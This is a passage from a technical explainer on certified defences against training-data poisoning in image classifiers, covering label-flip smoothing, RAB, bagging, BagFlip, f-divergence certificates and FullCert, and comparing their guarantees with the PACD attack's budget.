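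Retraining a deep network for many random sets of labels would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its output for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels. They could therefore bound the effect of the random flips with a standard inequality for sums of independent variables, and their certificate holds with certainty instead of with 99.9% confidence. In telling dogs from fish, the classifier kept 81.3% certified accuracy against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On the digits 1 and 7, its accuracy without an attack was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier.

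They suggest that the method also defends against clean-label poisoning, because altering an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to altering the label. The theorem doesn't support this, because it applies to two training sets with the same images and different labels. Changing pixels, as PACD does, also changes the weight that the fitted classifier gives to every label, so the guarantee doesn't cover PACD.

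### Gaussian noise on every training image

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added the noise to the training images instead. Their method draws Gaussian noise once for every image, trains a network on the noisy set, and repeats this to get 1,000 networks that vote on each test image. Write δᵢ for the attacker's change to training image i. The vote's winner stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

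The right side is the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues. It applies because the theorem treats the whole training set as one long list of pixel values. The radius therefore limits the combined change to all the images, and moving r images by a distance d each makes a combined change of d√r. When 1,000 networks all agree, the largest radius they can certify is about 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5. That covers 151 images moved by 0.1 each, or a single image moved by 1.2.

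Gaussian augmentation also adds noise to the training images, but it gives no such guarantee, and PACD did the most damage to networks trained with it. Unlike RAB, augmentation draws fresh noise at every training step. Over 200 passes through the data, the network trains on 200 noisy copies of each image, and averaging them would cut noise of 0.25 per pixel to about 0.018, less than the 0.03 by which PACD may change a pixel. In RAB, each network trains on only one noisy copy of each image, so it can't average the noise away.

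The certificate in RAB compares training with and without the attacker's pixel changes, on the same test image. Any wrong labels stay in both training sets, so the certificate covers changes to the training images but not to their labels. The general theorem behind it also allows noise and changes on the test image.

In the experiments, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is 60 or 50 images. Triggers had an l2 length of 0.1. They then tested only on triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network:

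| Dataset | Correct, with a certificate | Correct, with or without a certificate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy without RAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.5% | 41.2% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.5% | 42.9% | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 15.9% | 38.6% | 91.6% | 93.0% |

These figures are for a one-pixel trigger. The tiny training sets matter because altering all 60 MNIST images by 0.1 each would need an allowance of only 0.77, while altering the full set of 60,000 by the same amount would need 24.5.

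Networks trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues add a fixed noise pattern to the test image. They derive the pattern from a hash of each network's weights so that it counts as part of the network. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, they can compute the vote exactly, without sampling. This method worked on a table of email features but did poorly on raw images.

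### Training on small random bags

Bagging limits the effect of poisoning by training each network on a "bag" of k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the training set, which leaves out most of the poisoned examples. The networks then vote. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) proved how many poisoned examples such a vote can tolerate.

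Suppose the attacker alters a share a of the training images. A bag of k examples contains at least one altered image with probability

m = 1 − (1 − a)^k.

Bags without altered images produce the same votes as before. In the worst case, every bag with an altered image switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's share then falls by m and the runner-up's rises by m, so the label stays the same if the winner originally led by more than 2m. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger tolerance is possible without assumptions about the training method. Their theorem also covers inserted and deleted examples.

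Since a margin can't exceed 1, bagging certifies nothing once m reaches one half. For bags of 100, this happens when the attacker alters 0.69% of the training set, or about 415 of 60,000 MNIST images. With 1,000 networks the limit is slightly lower, because even a unanimous vote supports a margin of only about 0.96. (The developer has to divide the error probability of 0.1% among 10,000 test images and ten classes.)

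Smaller bags tolerate more poison but give each network less training data, as do smaller parts in deep partition aggregation. On MNIST, with bags of 100 examples, Jia and colleagues certified a correct label for 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned examples. On the digits 1 and 7 alone, they certified 97% of test images against 50 poisoned examples, while two earlier methods certified none. One used differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, and the other randomly flipped features and labels across the whole training set.

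CIFAR-10 needs larger bags, and with the default of 500 images per bag, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 69 altered training images. By starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, Jia and colleagues could cut the bags to 100 images and certify much more, but the guarantee holds only if nobody poisoned the pretrained network.

### Bags with random flips

Bagging treats an image with one altered pixel as if the attacker had replaced the whole image. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) adds noise to the bags to take advantage of cases where the attacker makes only small changes. After drawing a bag, it changes each feature to a different random value with some probability, and can do the same to the labels and the test input. These random flips may hide a single altered pixel.

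On MNIST, against an attacker who changes one pixel per image, BagFlip certified 46% of test images with 1% of the training set altered and 24% with 2% altered. Bagging alone certified none at either level. This version of BagFlip kept each pixel's value with probability 0.8. Its accuracy without poisoning was 90.7%, compared with 94.5% for bagging alone.

BagFlip's advantage disappears quickly as the number of altered pixels grows. With eight altered pixels per image, BagFlip certified almost exactly as much as it did with no limit on pixels, and plain bagging did better than BagFlip in either case. PACD slightly changes nearly every pixel, so a limit on the number of altered pixels doesn't restrict it.

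BagFlip can also add noise to the test input, so it can give joint certificates. For the digits 0 and 1, it certified 84.6% of test images with 3% of the training set altered, while RAB certified none at 1.5%. Both tests allowed a change of one pixel per image. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the joint certificates covered almost no poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one graphics processor to train 1,000 MNIST networks, about as long as bagging takes. They also had to precompute a table of certificates, which took two hours with a shortcut and 85 without it. Since the certificates hold with a stated confidence over a fixed number of predictions, the developer has to train a new set of networks once those predictions are used up. With deterministic methods such as deep partition aggregation, the developer can reuse the same networks indefinitely.

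### Four limits in one certificate

Rose and Oprea, in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bags with any of several kinds of noise. The table compares the four separate limits in their certificate with those in the earlier methods, and lists where each method gets its randomness:

| Method | Altered examples | Change to each training image | Label changes | Change to test image | Source of randomness |
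|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Limited number | None | Allowed | None | Label flips |
| Weber and colleagues | Any number | Limited total length over all images | None | None in the Gaussian certificate | Gaussian noise |
| Jia and colleagues | Limited number | Any | Allowed | None | Bags |
| Zhang and colleagues | Limited number | Limited number of features | Allowed | Limited number of features | Bags and flips |
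| Rose and Oprea | Limited number | Limited length | Allowed | Limited length | Bags, noise and label flips |

A training set of n examples has n^k possible bags, each with its own noise distribution. To simplify the problem, Rose and Oprea compare each clean bag with the poisoned bag drawn from the same positions in the dataset. They then group the bags by s, the number of altered images in each bag, which leaves only k + 1 cases.

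The simplest measure of how much two noise distributions differ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is at most τ, poisoning can lower the winner's vote share and raise the runner-up's by at most τ each, so a margin above 2τ is enough to certify the label.

When a bag contains s altered images, each moved by at most ε, the whole bag moves by at most ε√s. For Gaussian noise, the distance between the clean and poisoned bags is then at most

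2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1.

Averaging this over s gives τ. Take bags of 100, which Rose and Oprea use for some of their MNIST experiments, with σ = 0.5. Suppose the attacker alters 1% of the training set and moves each altered image by at most 1:

| Altered images in the bag | Probability | Distance after noise | Contribution to τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.683 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.843 | 0.156 |
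| 3 | 0.061 | 0.917 | 0.056 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | About 0.96 | 0.018 |

The total is 0.482, so a margin above 0.964 certifies the label. For bagging without noise, we have to count every bag with an altered image as lost, which gives τ = 0.634. The required margin would be 1.27, but a margin cannot exceed 1.

A margin of 0.964 means the winner needs about 98.2% of the vote if one rival gets the rest. 1,000 networks are too few to establish this reliably, since even a unanimous vote supports a margin of about 0.9635, right at the threshold. With 10,000 networks, about 99% must agree. Rose and Oprea's actual certificates use hockey-stick divergences, a family of distances that compare the two clouds more finely. In this example, they lower the required share from 98.2% to about 96.2%. They make no difference for plain bagging, because the simple test is already exact there.

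A joint certificate covers an attacker who also moves the test image by up to t, so ε√s in the formula becomes √(ε²s + t²). With t = 0.25, τ rises from 0.482 to 0.561, and the simple test fails even with a unanimous vote. The developer then needs the finer test, more noise or smaller bags.

These certificates may also understate the protection. Comparing matching bags is equivalent to assuming that the network is given each example's position in the dataset. Real networks aren't given this information, but nobody has yet used this fact to prove a larger guarantee.

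### Results and cost

Rose and Oprea's clearest improvement over RAB is in joint certificates for the digits 1 and 7. They certified more than 45% of test images against an attacker who could alter 2% of the training set, moving each altered image and the test image by an l2 distance of up to 1. Their version of RAB, with the same noise levels on the full training set, certified nothing useful when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of it.

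Most of the difference comes from the bags. Two percent of this training set is 260 images, and moving each by 1 uses about 16 of RAB's shared allowance. A bag of 100 images contains about two altered ones on average, so the noise only has to mask a change of about 1.4.

Adding noise to the labels helped less. It beat plain bagging only on two-class problems, where Rose and Oprea certified some predictions against changes to the pixels and labels of up to 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, flipping labels damaged training too much. Each example has only one label, whereas an image remains recognizable when noise changes all its pixels.

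They trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and list this as a limitation. Training takes less compute than the number of networks suggests, because each network trains on few images. On CIFAR-10, training 1,000 networks for 200 passes each on bags of 1,000 images takes 200 million image passes, the same as training about 20 networks for 200 passes on the full dataset. Each prediction then requires running all 1,000 networks.

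### Bounding every network that training could produce

*FullCert*, by Lorenz and colleagues, trains a single network without random noise or voting. It replaces the numbers in training with ranges that include every value the attacker could have caused, so its certificates hold with certainty.

The procedure follows ordinary training step by step:

1. Replace each pixel value in the training set with the range from ε below it to ε above it.
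2. Pass these ranges through the network's layers to get ranges for the outputs and the loss.
3. Work backward through the layers to get a range for each gradient.
4. Update the weights, which turns each weight into a range too.
5. After training, certify the test image as an ordinary bound-based certifier does, but with ranges for the weights too. If this succeeds, the label has a joint certificate.

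The attacker may change every pixel of every training image by up to ε, but can't change labels. The developer has to fix the starting weights and the order of the images, so the certificate covers only that training run.

The main difficulty is that the ranges keep growing. Suppose a single weight θ moves a tenth of the way toward a target y at each step:

θ_new = θ − 0.1(θ − y).

If the attacker can place y anywhere in a range of width 0.2, the true range of θ never gets wider than 0.2. But interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of θ as unrelated, so each step makes the calculated range 10% wider and then adds another 0.02. The calculated range is 0.32 wide after 10 steps and 23.3 wide after 50. It still contains every possible outcome, so the certificate would be valid, but it is too wide to certify anything.

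Training a real network takes thousands of steps, each with millions of multiplications. Lorenz and colleagues chose plain intervals because they are quick to compute and easy to multiply. More precise shapes would grow more slowly, but they take more computation and are harder to multiply. The experiments show the method is feasible on two datasets, but it has not been shown to work on networks like the ones PACD attacks.

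According to Rose and Oprea, Sosnin and colleagues (2025) extended the same kind of range calculation to gradient-based training. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the type of model, certifying support vector machines and graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked items. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks train, which makes the effect of poisoned data simple enough to optimize over directly. These certificates don't carry over to an ordinary ResNet-20.

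### PACD's budget beside the certified ones

PACD alters far more images than any of these certificates cover, and it perturbs each one too much for moderate noise to mask. The table compares PACD's budgets with the strongest results that have clear figures. The figures for deep partition aggregation are half of Levine and Feizi's tolerances, because those count each altered image twice.

| Attack or defence | Dataset | Altered images | l2 change to each | Test images certified correct |
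|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACD, whole class | CIFAR-10 | About 4,500 | Up to 1.66 | – |
| PACD, five chosen birds | CIFAR-10 | 500 | Up to 3.3 | – |
| PACD, whole class | MNIST | More than 5,000 | Up to 2.8 | – |
| Partition aggregation, 50 parts | CIFAR-10 | 4 | Any | 50% |
| Partition aggregation, 1,200 parts | MNIST | 224 | Any | 50% |
| Bagging, bags of 100 | MNIST | 100 | Any | 91.1% |
| Rose and Oprea, joint certificate | MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 260 | Up to 1 | Over 45% |

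Changing the settings doesn't make bagging or partition aggregation practical against PACD, which alters about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. For bagging to certify anything, more than half of the bags must be free of altered images. This limits each bag to six images, too few to include one from each of the ten classes. Partition aggregation would need at least 18,000 parts, with two or three images in each.

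Noise doesn't help with larger bags either. A bag of 100 would contain about ten altered images, which together could move it by a distance of 5.3. σ would have to be nearly 4 to bring the total variation distance below one half, even though pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Under RAB, the whole attack adds up to a distance of about 112. Even if 1,000 networks all gave the same prediction, certifying that distance would require a σ above 45.

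PACD's limit on MNIST is also past the point where limiting the change to each image helps. Rose and Oprea found that a limit of 1 gave much larger certificates than plain bagging, but a limit of 2 gave almost the same certificates as plain bagging. This follows from the formula for τ. With 1% of images altered and σ = 0.5, raising the limit from 1 to 2 raises τ from 0.482 to 0.616, close to the 0.634 for unlimited changes. At PACD's limit of 2.8, τ is 0.632.

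*FullCert* assumes the same kind of limit as PACD, capping the change to each pixel but not the number of images changed. A certificate at a cap of 0.03 would cover PACD against every CIFAR-10 class at once. But the calculated ranges would have to stay narrow through the full training of a ResNet-20, which is unlikely with plain intervals.

Current methods come closer to covering the smaller attack, on five chosen birds. It alters 1% of the training set, so bagging could in principle certify a bird's label with bags of up to 68 images. Jia and colleagues used bags of 100 with pretrained features, so somewhat smaller bags might still give usable accuracy. That would protect only the label, and a joint certificate that also protected the radius would need a larger voting margin.
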